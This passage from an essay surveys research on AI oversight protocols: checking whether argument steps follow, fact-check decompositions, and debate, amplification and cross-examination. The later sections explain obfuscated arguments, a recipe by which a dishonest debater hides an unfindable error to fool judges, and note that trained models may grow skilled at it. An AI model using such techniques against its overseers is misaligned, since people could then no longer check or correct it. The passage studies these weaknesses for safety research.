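The most direct method is to show a person or a model one step of the argument and ask whether the premises support the conclusion. Ought used this method in its film-review experiment, where judges often overlooked missing evidence. Part of the problem is that "support" can mean anything from strict proof to an inference most people would accept. Weir and colleagues found that earlier datasets had mostly asked annotators whether the reasoning "goes wrong", and that the annotators often disagreed.

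Weir and colleagues wrote a more detailed standard based on *informal logic*, the study of arguments in everyday language. In the 1970s, Johnson and Blair had proposed that the premises of a good argument should be relevant, acceptable and sufficient. Weir and colleagues turned these three criteria into scales from 1 to 5, added a fourth scale for redundancy, and wrote more than 30 conditions linking particular flaws to particular scores. A premise is irrelevant if it makes no difference on its own, and redundant if it makes no difference when the other premises are present. Four of the researchers then rated about 1,000 steps, each with two or three premises, that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had generated for questions about school science and facts from Wikipedia.

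Only 27% of the steps received a passing score for sufficiency, which was 4 or 5. About half contained an irrelevant premise, and 36% contained a redundant one. In one failed step, a model's argument was that Ordos City is in western China because it is mostly rural and mostly rural areas of China are often in the west.

The 27% doesn't estimate how often a model's decomposition is sufficient in the sense used here, because Weir and colleagues used a different standard. They let minor gaps pass if an ordinary reader wouldn't mind them. For the science questions, their sufficiency score also depended on whether the premises were true. Some steps were deliberate arguments for wrong answers, and all of these failed in the science set because true premises can't establish a wrong answer. For the Wikipedia questions, they didn't rate whether premises were true, and a few steps towards wrong answers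 passed. That is correct for a test of sufficiency alone, since false premises can logically imply a false conclusion.

The detailed instructions made people more consistent. Before discussing their differences, pairs of annotators agreed on 79% of the steps, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets. Yet these annotators had written the standard themselves, and they still disagreed on about one step in five. Weir and colleagues note that another dataset, BaRDa, had discarded many steps because of low agreement. A classifier tested on the remaining steps will tend to look better than it would on the disputed ones, where an overseer most needs help.

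Models did poorly on the new dataset, and no method reached 70 out of 100 on the main measure. That measure combines *precision*, the share of accepted steps that pass, with *recall*, the share of passing steps that the model accepts, and gives more weight to precision. On the science questions, GPT-4 accepted 90% of the passing steps, but only 55% of the steps it accepted passed. A much smaller model trained on GPT-4's ratings accepted steps more selectively, with a precision of 68% and a recall of 57%. For an overseer, wrongly accepting a step is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one, so the smaller model was arguably the better judge. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

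Weir and colleagues also used the trained classifiers to filter steps in TreeWise, a system that answers questions by building trees of premises. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.2% on science questions with a clean set of facts, and from 46.1% to 51.3% on the Wikipedia questions. The trees also received higher quality scores, with each tree taking the score of its weakest step. The gain in quality is harder to interpret because GPT-4 gave these scores and had also supplied the ratings used to train the classifiers. Some of the gain may only show that the system had learned to produce steps that GPT-4 rates highly.

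### What real decompositions leave out

All these tests depend on someone noticing what is missing, and a study of political fact-checking shows that this can require knowledge beyond the claim being checked. In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) had people read claims along with professional fact-checkers' explanations of their verdicts, then write yes/no subquestions that would lead to the same verdicts. They sorted 285 of these subquestions, from 100 claims, into *literal* ones, which anyone could write after reading the claim, and *implied* ones, which require further knowledge. There was about one implied subquestion per claim.

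The implied subquestions are often the ones that make a set sufficient. For the claim that no other country comes close to the number of gun deaths in the United States, one implied subquestion was whether the United States also has the highest *rate*, since a large country can have the most deaths without having the highest rate. In another case, Joe Biden cited statistics that were individually correct but came from different periods, so the comparison was misleading and the fact-checkers rated the claim half true. Someone who checked only the individual figures would have found them all correct and reached the wrong verdict.

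Chen and colleagues also classified the implied subquestions by the knowledge needed to think of them. About 39% required knowledge of the subject, 38% required wider context, such as the history behind a claim, 17% depended on what the speaker was hinting at, and 7% depended on careful use of statistics. Given only the claims, a 2022 model produced 74% of the literal subquestions but just 18% of the implied ones. Given the fact-checkers' explanations as well, it produced 95% of the literal subquestions and 50% of the implied ones. Newer models presumably contain more knowledge, but the gap also reflects the task, because nothing in a claim's wording points to the implied questions.

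One way to look for omissions is to have a second person write their own decomposition and compare the two. When Chen and colleagues did this for 50 claims, 18.4% of the subquestions had no equivalent in the other person's set. They treat this as high agreement, but both people had read the same explanation by a professional fact-checker, so they were likely to miss the same things. A fairer test would have them work from different evidence.

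Another test is to ask people whether the subquestions would be enough. In a separate study, Chen and colleagues had raters score sets of subquestions from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the rater could judge the claim accurately once they knew the answers. The average was 3.6, higher than the 2.9 for an earlier dataset but well short of 5, even though the people who wrote the questions knew how the fact-checkers had reached their verdicts.

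The researchers also calculated verdicts from the subanswers by converting the share of "yes" answers to one of six ratings, from "pants on fire" to "true". On 50 claims, this gave exactly the right rating 29% of the time, compared with 18% for random guessing. Removing irrelevant subquestions by hand raised accuracy to 45%. The subanswers may still have been sufficient, because the aggregation rule was crude. It gave every subquestion the same weight and treated "yes" as support for the claim even when "yes" counted against it. In any test that applies a fixed rule, a wrong result can come from the rule or from the questions.

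### Writing the missing premise down

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated premises by fixed rules. To translate a decomposition into its language, people have to write down their unstated assumptions. Suppose the original rating is 44, the cut x is either 0 or 10, and the goal is to prove that 44 − x is at least 40. The proof succeeds when x is 0 and fails when x is 10, so the missing subquestion is which value x has.

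The program can't check whether the premises are true, or whether the formal statement means the same as the original words. Anyone who adds x = 0 as a premise gets a valid proof. Someone could also translate "the rating is 44" as a statement about the *current* rating, and the proof would be valid without mentioning a cut, even though the register gives only the original figure. A person therefore has to compare the translation with the original, which may take as much expertise as judging the step itself. Weir and colleagues mention an earlier method in which someone translates explanations into logical form and a trained specialist in meaning then assesses them. They designed their own ratings to require neither.

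Safety engineers have a less formal way to identify the missing premise. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system such as an aircraft or a reactor is safe enough for a particular use. It splits a main claim into subclaims, and some versions include a *side-claim* with each split to explain why the subclaims establish the claim above them. For example, the main claim might be that engineers have dealt with every hazard, with one subclaim for each known hazard. The side-claim might then be that the list of hazards is complete and that no two hazards become dangerous in combination.

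A side-claim resembles the statement Harth requires at the end of every explanation, that the other parts imply the conclusion. But Harth's statement may be purely logical, while a side-claim usually includes factual assertions that need their own evidence. In the bridge example, the side-claim would be that the truck may cross if the current rating is at least 40 tonnes, and that the only change the authority could have made was a single 10-tonne cut. Asking "What would make this false?" identifies repairs, height limits and cuts of other sizes as possible counterexamples.

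A side-claim is useful only if it is specific. People filling in a template can write "these subclaims are sufficient" under every split, which restates the claim that needs support and gives a reviewer nothing to check. "No closure, height limit or other restriction applies to this bridge" is easier to challenge, because a reviewer knows which records would contradict it.

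## How do debate and amplification check that a step follows?

Suppose a person using amplification wants to know whether the truck may cross, and asks only about the original rating. The model correctly answers "44". If the person notices that this isn't enough, they can ask another subquestion before answering the main question. If they don't notice, they conclude that the truck may cross, and the model trains on that conclusion.

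Irving and colleagues describe amplification as training three components: an answerer that answers questions, a questioner that writes subquestions, and a checker that turns the subanswers into a main answer. All three learn from examples of what the person did or concluded, and no component is rewarded for pointing out that the subanswers are insufficient. So if the person forgets about cuts, the questioner learns to leave them out, the checker learns to draw the conclusion without them, and the answerer learns to repeat that conclusion.

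Irving and colleagues suggest training the questioner against the answerer instead, so that the questioner looks for subquestions that expose inconsistent answers. This would bring amplification close to debate. Without that change, amplification relies on a person to think of the question that exposes a false answer, while debate relies only on a strong opponent to expose it and on the judge to understand the objection.

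### An opponent with a reason to object

The central claim of the 2018 debate proposal is that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test for each kind of question. They illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

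The judge might have felt ready to choose Bali after the second statement, without thinking about passports. The debate therefore stops when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. In amplification, the person combining the subanswers has no one to bring up the passport.

Irving and colleagues also hoped that judges could check whether a step follows without understanding every word in it. In their example, a dispute about a very long proof comes down to four statements. Both debaters accept that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies the fourth, that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows no category theory can still see that it follows from the other three, so Bob wins. Irving and colleagues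 admit that the example may leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

They were less sure about conclusions that rest on several lines of evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the parts, as in the prime-counting debate, but Irving and colleagues say it isn't clear that it works in general. The original proposal therefore has no general way to check the step from subanswers to main answer.

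### What the PSPACE result says

The theoretical result replaces the human judge with an efficient program H, which takes a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs "yes" or "no". Here "efficient" means that its running time is at most a polynomial in the length of its input. Longer debates allow the same kind of judge to settle harder questions:

| Statements before H decides | The answer is "yes" when | Class of questions |
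|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) is "yes" | P |
| One, by Alice | Alice can find an x for which H(q, x) is "yes" | NP |
| Two | Alice can find an x for which H(q, x, y) is "yes" whatever y Bob chooses | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | Alice can get a "yes" however Bob replies | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, provided that its state can always be described briefly. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is an efficient judge for which the best play by both sides gives the right answer. Debate under these rules can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could try every possible debate in turn, storing only one transcript at a time.

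The theorem lets us *choose* the judge H to suit the problem, so H always knows what a given set of statements establishes. An overseer has to use the human judges available, who may accept a step that doesn't follow. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave the question of how well humans judge to experiments.

The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A debate needs only about 200 halvings to count the primes among numbers of up to 200 binary digits. But Alice must know the total, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Bob must also know which half-count is wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding the flawed subanswer may be much harder than writing the subquestions. The next section covers obfuscated arguments, which rely on this difficulty.

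### Choosing one dispute

In late 2019, researchers at OpenAI tried debate with people in all the roles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on tricky physics questions between two people who understood the answer, one of whom had to defend a wrong one. The goal was for non-expert judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with very smart judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In a debate about melting ice, one responded to a question about uneven density by asking what it meant and then asking their own question.

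The researchers replaced free discussion with rounds, each about one claim and one objection to it:

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their side with two to four short claims.
2. Each debater may object to particular claims in the other's argument, or to its overall structure.
3. The debater facing an objection either concedes it, which adds it to their argument, or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
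5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a depth limit, the judge decides the final round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

Both debaters present an argument at the same time because whoever chose how to frame the problem seemed to have an advantage. The rules don't specify how to choose the objection in step 4, so as a precaution the researchers let the dishonest debater choose it.

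If the debate ends before the depth limit, the judge should assume that no other obvious objection would have succeeded. An opponent's failure to object is therefore evidence that the argument is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on when debaters choose to object, and Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure they hadn't got the judge's instructions right. For example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to try any objection with a better chance than that, even a bad one.

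### When every claim is true but the conclusion is false

Narrowing a debate to one disputed claim helps only if one of the claims is false. Suppose the authority has cut the bridge's rating from 44 tonnes to 34. Alice argues that the truck may cross because the original rating was 44 and 44 is more than 40. Both claims are true, so if Bob has to dispute one of them, he loses.

The 2019 rules let him object to the structure of the argument. In the version Barnes and Christiano described a year later, every argument includes a question about that structure. By then, the debates were about which answer to a question is better, partly because people can't always agree on whether a claim is "true". The standard example is "The King of France is bald", when there is no king. Each debater gives several subquestions with answers, each answer conditional on that debater's earlier answers. The additional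 question, which Barnes and Christiano call the meta-debate question, is which main answer is better, *given* the questions and answers in that round.

Bob can now accept both of Alice's claims and dispute whether they support her answer. He argues that the truck may not cross, and supports this with a new subquestion, whether the authority has cut the rating. If Alice denies the cut, they can debate what the records show. If she accepts it, she needs another reason to let the truck cross. Bob has pointed to world 2, where Alice's subanswers are correct but her main answer is wrong, and offered evidence that it is the actual world.

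This would have let the opposing expert in Ought's film-review experiment explain why the main claim didn't follow, though the judges might still have accepted the claim.

However, debate tests something weaker than logical sufficiency. Suppose the authority never cut the rating, and Alice still asks only about the original figure. Her decomposition is insufficient, but the truck is allowed to cross. Bob has no true objection that would change the answer, so Alice rightly wins. The debate tests whether the missing subquestion matters for this bridge and doesn't require Alice to ask every subquestion that could matter for some other bridge.

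This saves work, but it makes the judge dependent on Bob. If there has been a cut that Bob doesn't know about, the judge sees the same debate as if there had been no cut. A direct test of sufficiency would have rejected Alice's decomposition whether or not there had been a cut.

### What ends the regress?

Bob's argument about the cut also rests on subanswers, and Alice can dispute whether they support his conclusion. Her argument will rest on subanswers too, so Bob can dispute whether those support hers. Logic alone doesn't determine where the dispute should stop.

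Barnes and Christiano encountered a practical version of the problem. When they randomly selected which debater chose the next dispute, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. A depth limit guarantees that the debate ends, but the remaining dispute may still be too hard for the judge.

Their solution was to ask both debaters, after each round, whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater chooses the next dispute, and if both would, the protocol selects one of them at random. Repeating a question now lowers a debater's score with no benefit. But if the judge is about to accept a misleading argument, the honest debater has a good reason to give up some score for another round.

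The debate therefore ends at a step that neither side thinks is worth expanding. In the bridge example, that step might be "The original rating was 44, there has been no cut, and nothing else restricts crossing, so a 40-tonne truck may cross." Debate can make this final inference small and easy, but the judge still has to see, without further argument, that it follows.

### Words that change meaning between steps

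Suppose Alice argues in two steps: the rating is 44 tonnes, and if the rating is 44 tonnes, a 40-tonne truck may cross. If the authority has cut the rating to 34, each step is correct on one reading of "the rating", but no reading makes both correct:

| Meaning of "the rating" | Is the rating 44? | Would a rating of 44 be enough for the truck to cross? |
|---|---|---|
| The original rating | Yes | No, because there may have been a cut |
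| The current rating | No, it is 34 | Yes |

If Bob attacks the first step, Alice says she meant the original rating, and if he attacks the second, she says she meant the current one. Barnes and colleagues saw this in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater said that when the air escaped, the iceberg's "displacement" increased and water spilled over. The displacement of the remaining ice did increase, but water would have spilled over only if the displacement of the ice and air together had increased.

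A judge can't just penalise ambiguity, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also be ambiguous. Bob can ask what one word means, but an argument may contain more ambiguous terms than the judge has time to clarify.

Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced *cross-examination*, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved when she made a statement. The copy doesn't know which step Bob will attack, so it can't tailor its answer. Bob attacks the second step if the copy says that "the rating" meant the original rating, and the first step if it says the current rating. He can also ask several times and show the judge any contradiction. If the copy refuses to commit to an answer, Bob can show the judge that too, and Alice should not be able to rely on the claim later.

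Another of their examples shows how this exposes a bad inference. A dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four, and argues in part that two of them are "between 5 and 10". Under cross-examination, the debater says that this means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim that it contains two is false. If the debater had included 5 in the range, that claim would have been true, but the honest debater could have attacked the step that adds this count to the number of primes up to 5, because it counts 5 twice.

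An earlier experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that commitment helps. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and a trained judge saw only the six pixels they revealed. When the six pixels were instead picked at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose them, the honest program won 74.4% of the time if the liar could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, and 88.9% if the liar had to name its digit in advance. Naming a digit is much simpler than fixing the meaning of every phrase in an argument, so this is only indirect evidence for cross-examination.

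In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose supporting evidence is exponentially long. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The practical evidence is limited. Barnes and colleagues report that the method seemed promising in several examples, but they give no accuracy figures. They couldn't copy human debaters, so they proposed going back to the ambiguous statement whenever an answer surprised the opponent, which relies on good faith. Training models to debate this way might also be unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with one another but the opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

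### A rule that can reject a decomposition

In the recent formal theory of debate, an aggregation rule checks the step instead of the opponent. Li and colleagues call the rule a one-step aggregator. Let x be the main question, y = (y₁, …, y_q) the subquestions, and z = (z₁, …, z_q) the answers given to them. All the answers are yes or no. The rule M first accepts or rejects the decomposition, whatever the answers are. If M accepts it, M must return a main answer for every possible z, and it must satisfy

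M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever every zᵢ is correct,

where L(x) is the correct main answer.

For the bridge, the rule could accept the questions "Was the original rating 44?" and "Has the authority cut it?", and return "yes" only if the first answer is "yes" and the second is "no". It should reject the first question by itself, because its answer alone doesn't settle the main question.

Alice states her main answer first, then gives her subquestions and subanswers. She loses immediately if the rule rejects the decomposition or returns a different main answer from hers. If she passes both tests but her main answer is wrong, at least one subanswer must be wrong, because the rule would have returned the correct main answer if they were all correct. The rule has already checked that the subanswers support the conclusion, so Bob doesn't have to argue about that. He picks a subanswer, and Alice has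 to defend it in the same way, until they reach a leaf that the judge can decide. How he should pick depends on the stability of the rule, as a later section explains.

The definition alone allows rules that check nothing. If the question is whether the truck may cross one particular bridge, and the correct answer is "yes", then a rule that accepts any subquestions and always returns "yes" satisfies the definition, even if the only subquestion is about the weather. The same problem arose with mathematical questions, where a fixed main answer makes every decomposition count as sufficient.

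Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the rule before the debate starts. This prevents Alice from choosing "always yes" once she knows the question, and a rule that has to work for many bridges can't return "yes" for all of them. But the rule takes the question as input, so it could compute the main answer without using the subanswers and still satisfy the definition for every question. The assumption that the rule is simple and efficient excludes this, provided that the main questions are hard.

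A simple rule agreed in advance could still contain an exception. For example, it might handle most bridges properly but always return "yes" for one bridge that Alice expects to come up. If the truck may cross that bridge, the exception is consistent with the definition. Li and colleagues also require that people can easily verify the rule meets the definition. To verify the exception, the judge would have to answer the main question of whether the truck may cross that bridge.

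The rule is allowed to reject valid decompositions that are hard to verify. A rule that rejects everything satisfies the definition, but then even an honest Alice always loses. A good rule therefore has to accept most of the obviously valid decompositions and no invalid ones.

Li and colleagues' main example shows how much this depends on human judgement. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Each subquestion is whether a particular published paper is correct and supports the claim, and the rule is to take a majority vote. This works only if the majority of papers is a reliable guide to the truth. If journals published the favourable results and rejected the unfavourable ones, every subanswer can be correct and the majority still wrong. Bob could make this argument in a structured debate, but once everyone has agreed on the majority rule, he can only dispute what Alice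 says about individual papers.

Requiring people to verify the rule is also a strong assumption outside mathematics, given how often Weir and colleagues' annotators disagreed about individual steps.

### One person and one model

Users often have just one model and nobody to argue against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposed a protocol for this situation in September 2026. The model makes a claim, and the person asks for details and checks them. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or if they run out of rounds before collecting enough evidence. Only passed checks count towards acceptance, however persuasive the model's explanation is.

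In the main example, an organiser checks a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. They first list every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, they pick one at random and check it against the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule fails at least one, its chance of passing each check is at most 1 − 1/J, regardless of the model's output.

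In general, let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check. The person's evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by q. They accept the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim to at most δ. To allow for human mistakes, they replace q with 1 − c(1 − q) if they carry out each check correctly with probability at least c.

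The guarantee can require many random checks. With 20 requirements and a 5% limit on false acceptance, a person who never makes mistakes needs 59 random checks, all passed, although checking every requirement once would take only 20. If each random check has at least a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, five are enough.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 99% of rounds, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 55% chance of being accepted after 59 rounds. There is no evidence so far on how real people perform. In the researchers' simulations, a second model played the person, and whether accepted answers were more accurate than the others depended on the task and the pair of models.

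The organiser can use follow-up questions to investigate suspicious entries, but these don't automatically have a known chance of catching a conflict. The organiser can keep a weaker guarantee by still checking a random requirement some of the time. For example, if half the checks are random, a false schedule with 20 requirements has at most a 97.5% chance of passing each check, so the organiser needs 119 passes instead of 59.

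The organiser has to write the list before hearing from the model, so the model can't influence what it includes. The organiser must also make sure at this stage that the list is complete, because the protocol takes the chance of catching a false claim as given. Suppose two overlapping sessions both need the only projector, but the list covers only speakers and rooms. The schedule will pass every check, however many rounds the organiser allows, whereas in a debate an opponent could mention the projector.

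## Why can valid steps still hide an error that nobody can find?

If every step in a tree is valid and the main answer is wrong, at least one leaf must be wrong, and the judge can recognise a wrong leaf on seeing it. In a debate, Bob only has to show the judge that leaf. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded that he often can't, because a dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know contains a mistake that neither can find. They called this an *obfuscated argument* and had no fix for it.

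### One false leaf, anywhere in the tree

Suppose Alice claims that the truck may cross, and both debaters know that it may not. She argues by cases, claiming that it may cross if the last inspection was in an even-numbered year, and that it may cross if the last inspection was in an odd-numbered year. These two claims entail her conclusion, so the decomposition is sufficient. Bob knows that one of them is false, but he can't say which without knowing the year.

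This relies on the logician's "if", where "if B, then X", written B ⇒ X, is false only when B is true and X is false. If the inspection was in an even-numbered year, the claim about odd-numbered years counts as true, because it describes a case that didn't arise.

Barnes and Christiano turn this into a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

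1. A
2. A ⇒ F

Together, the two claims entail F. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. Either way, exactly one of them is false.

Bob challenges one of the two, and Alice has to defend it. Call the challenged claim X. She picks a new statement B, again about 50% likely, and claims B ⇒ X and (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X. The second of these looks odd, but it is equivalent to "if not B, then X", so she is arguing by cases again. There are four possibilities:

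| X | B | B ⇒ X | (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | **false** | true |
| false | false | true | **false** |

A true claim therefore splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false one. The tree starts with one false claim, F, so every level has exactly one false claim. After k rounds of splitting, there are 2^k leaves, and one of them is false. Which leaf is false depends on the truth of k of Alice's chosen statements, one per level. If each statement is 50% likely to be true given the ones above it, every leaf has the same 2^−k chance of being the false one. That is about one in a thousand after ten rounds and one in a million after twenty.

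The lower splits take their awkward form to avoid adding errors to the tree. If Alice instead defended a true A with the simpler pair B and B ⇒ A, a false B would be a second error, and each extra error gives Bob another chance to find one.

This argument passes all the checks described so far. The aggregation rule accepts each step and computes the right answer from correct subanswers. Bob can't object to the structure, because each conclusion follows. He can say that the two claims in a pair can't both be true, but he can't tell which one to challenge. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an opponent in this position can do no better than guess at random. After twenty random choices, the judge will almost certainly be looking at a true leaf, and Alice will win.

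### Factors and intervals

The best-known example comes from cryptography. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover them from the product. The Miller–Rabin test can still show quickly that a number isn't prime, without finding a factor. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about such a product, which Alice claims is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob picks an interval, she divides it again, and so on.

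Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. Its smaller prime factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, so if Alice halves the range of possible factors each round, the debate takes about 1,024 rounds to reach a single candidate. The judge divides by that candidate, finds that it isn't a factor, and sides with Alice. To win, Bob would have to pick the half containing the factor every round, and if he could do that reliably, he could factor the number.

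The prime-counting debate from the first section fails in a similar way when the debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count exactly within small blocks of numbers but can only estimate the count for longer ranges. Suppose there are 1,024 blocks, and Alice's total is too high by eight. She spreads the excess evenly, so each half-count is too high by about four, each quarter by about two, and so on. About eight blocks end up with a wrong count. If Bob has to choose at random, his chance of reaching one of them is less than 1%.

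Alice can also attack Bob's argument. His case against RSA-2048 rests on a proof that the primality test works, and she can claim that one step of it is wrong but that she doesn't know which. Each debater now claims that the other's argument contains an error nobody can find. Every step of Bob's proof that the judge checks is correct, and so are almost all of the intervals the judge checks in Alice's argument.

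Changing who wins by default doesn't solve this. If an argument wins unless somebody finds a flaw in it, Alice wins with her intervals. If it loses whenever an opponent insists it has a hidden flaw, she can defeat any long honest argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said that draws worried her as much as dishonest wins, because a protocol that always ends in a draw is useless.

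Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring itself would defeat debate. The proof for the primality test is short, and an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Alice's failure to name the faulty step therefore counts against her, and Bob can explain this to the judge. The serious cases are those in which Bob can't explain this, because he may not know how hard an error in his own argument would be to find, or may know only from long experience with similar problems, which is difficult to convey in a debate.

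### The experiments with people

Barnes came across the problem in 2019, while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was sure the distances would be equal if there were no friction, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw.

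In the 2020 experiments, the debaters were researchers and contractors, and the judges were mostly online workers. Many of the early judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team added a screening test. Judges had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. The debate questions included the iceberg problem from the previous section, one about a circular train track and one about a ball on a string. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The only easy way to find the flaw was to look at every node.

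A dishonest debater can also do this in ordinary language, using a looser method than the logical recipe. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each claim in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending a claim that happens to be true or have collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

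Distrusting arguments that are long and depend on every step would also mean distrusting the honest arguments, which had the same problem. Two of the honest trees that Barnes and Christiano mapped out had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded. Another had more than 20 nodes with only one branch expanded to a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had been asked about one particular node in that tree, because the available quotations didn't support the claim well enough.

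The disagreements at the leaves were also tiny, at most the gap between roughly 100% and 96% mentioned earlier. If 30 independent steps each had a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only 29%. So a judge who can't tell 96% from 100% at each step can't tell a sound 30-step argument from one that is probably wrong.

It is also hard to call an argument suspicious just because nobody would really reason that way. Experts often reach a conclusion through shortcuts that a layperson wouldn't accept, so even an honest debater may have to present an argument that looks nothing like their own reasoning.

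This evidence is much weaker than its influence suggests. It includes no accuracy figures, and when a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that other people shouldn't necessarily be convinced. She thought an experienced physicist might notice something fishy in some of them, for example that they used forces where an energy argument would be simpler. It was less clear that obfuscation helped in free-form debates, because the dishonest debater already had easier tricks, such as evading questions.

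The experiments could also understate the problem, because people may not be very good at constructing obfuscated arguments, and a model trained to win debates might become much better at it. The logical recipe and the factoring example prove, independently of the experiments, that such arguments exist. It remains uncertain how common they are for the kinds of question an overseer would ask.

### The same tree without a liar

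Amplification has the same problem, even though it has no dishonest debater. According to a reply beneath Barnes and Christiano's post, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Such a decomposition can look just like a good one, and it isn't always possible to tell them apart without unpacking the whole tree of subquestions.

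Suppose a person asks whether a number with two large prime factors is prime, and splits the question into whether each interval contains a factor. This split is natural, and correct answers to the subquestions would settle the main question. At the bottom of the tree, the model divides by a single candidate, and "no" is almost always correct. The same is true of short intervals one level up, so the model can score nearly perfectly in training by always saying "no". It will also say "no" for the long intervals, where it can't find the factor, and the person will combine these answers and wrongly conclude that the number is prime. Checking a sample of the leaves would turn up no errors.

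In this case, good faith does not protect the person from error. Someone who had split the question by steps of the Miller–Rabin test would have got the right answer, but a non-mathematician could not tell from the two trees which to prefer. This extends Harth's worry about who finds the decomposition, because the person has to find subquestions that are both easy for the judge and within the model's abilities, and may have no way to check whether the model can answer them.

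### Writing the whole argument down

One response is to write out the whole argument instead of exploring a single path. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice does this in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

This works because Bob can now read every step, and the theory assumes he can predict what a person would say about each one, so he can find the wrong one. In the logical recipe, Alice would have to write down all 2^k leaves, and Bob would have time to check them. For RSA-2048, she would need a line for every possible factor, far more than any computer could write. But Bob's calculation for the primality test is short enough to write out in full.

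The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When human judgement is consistent, the number of judgements needed stays constant however long the argument is, so raters might read only a few sentences of a long legal contract.

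Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions on which people disagree. In their example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice states what share of people would agree that a particular study is flawed, such as three quarters. If Bob challenges her figure, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to it. The number of judgements needed here grows with the square of how much small changes in them can affect the conclusion.

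The drawback is that somebody has to write the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give the example of a model that writes software, which would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In ordinary recursive debate, it would only have to explain the parts that Bob disputes.

That makes the method usable only when a complete argument exists at a manageable length. Barnes and Christiano say that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA, where a short written proof can convince an efficient checker that uses random numbers. This is a large step down from PSPACE and NEXP, the classes in the earlier theorems. They also think the loss matters in practice, because experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write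 an argument that gives a layperson the same confidence at every step.

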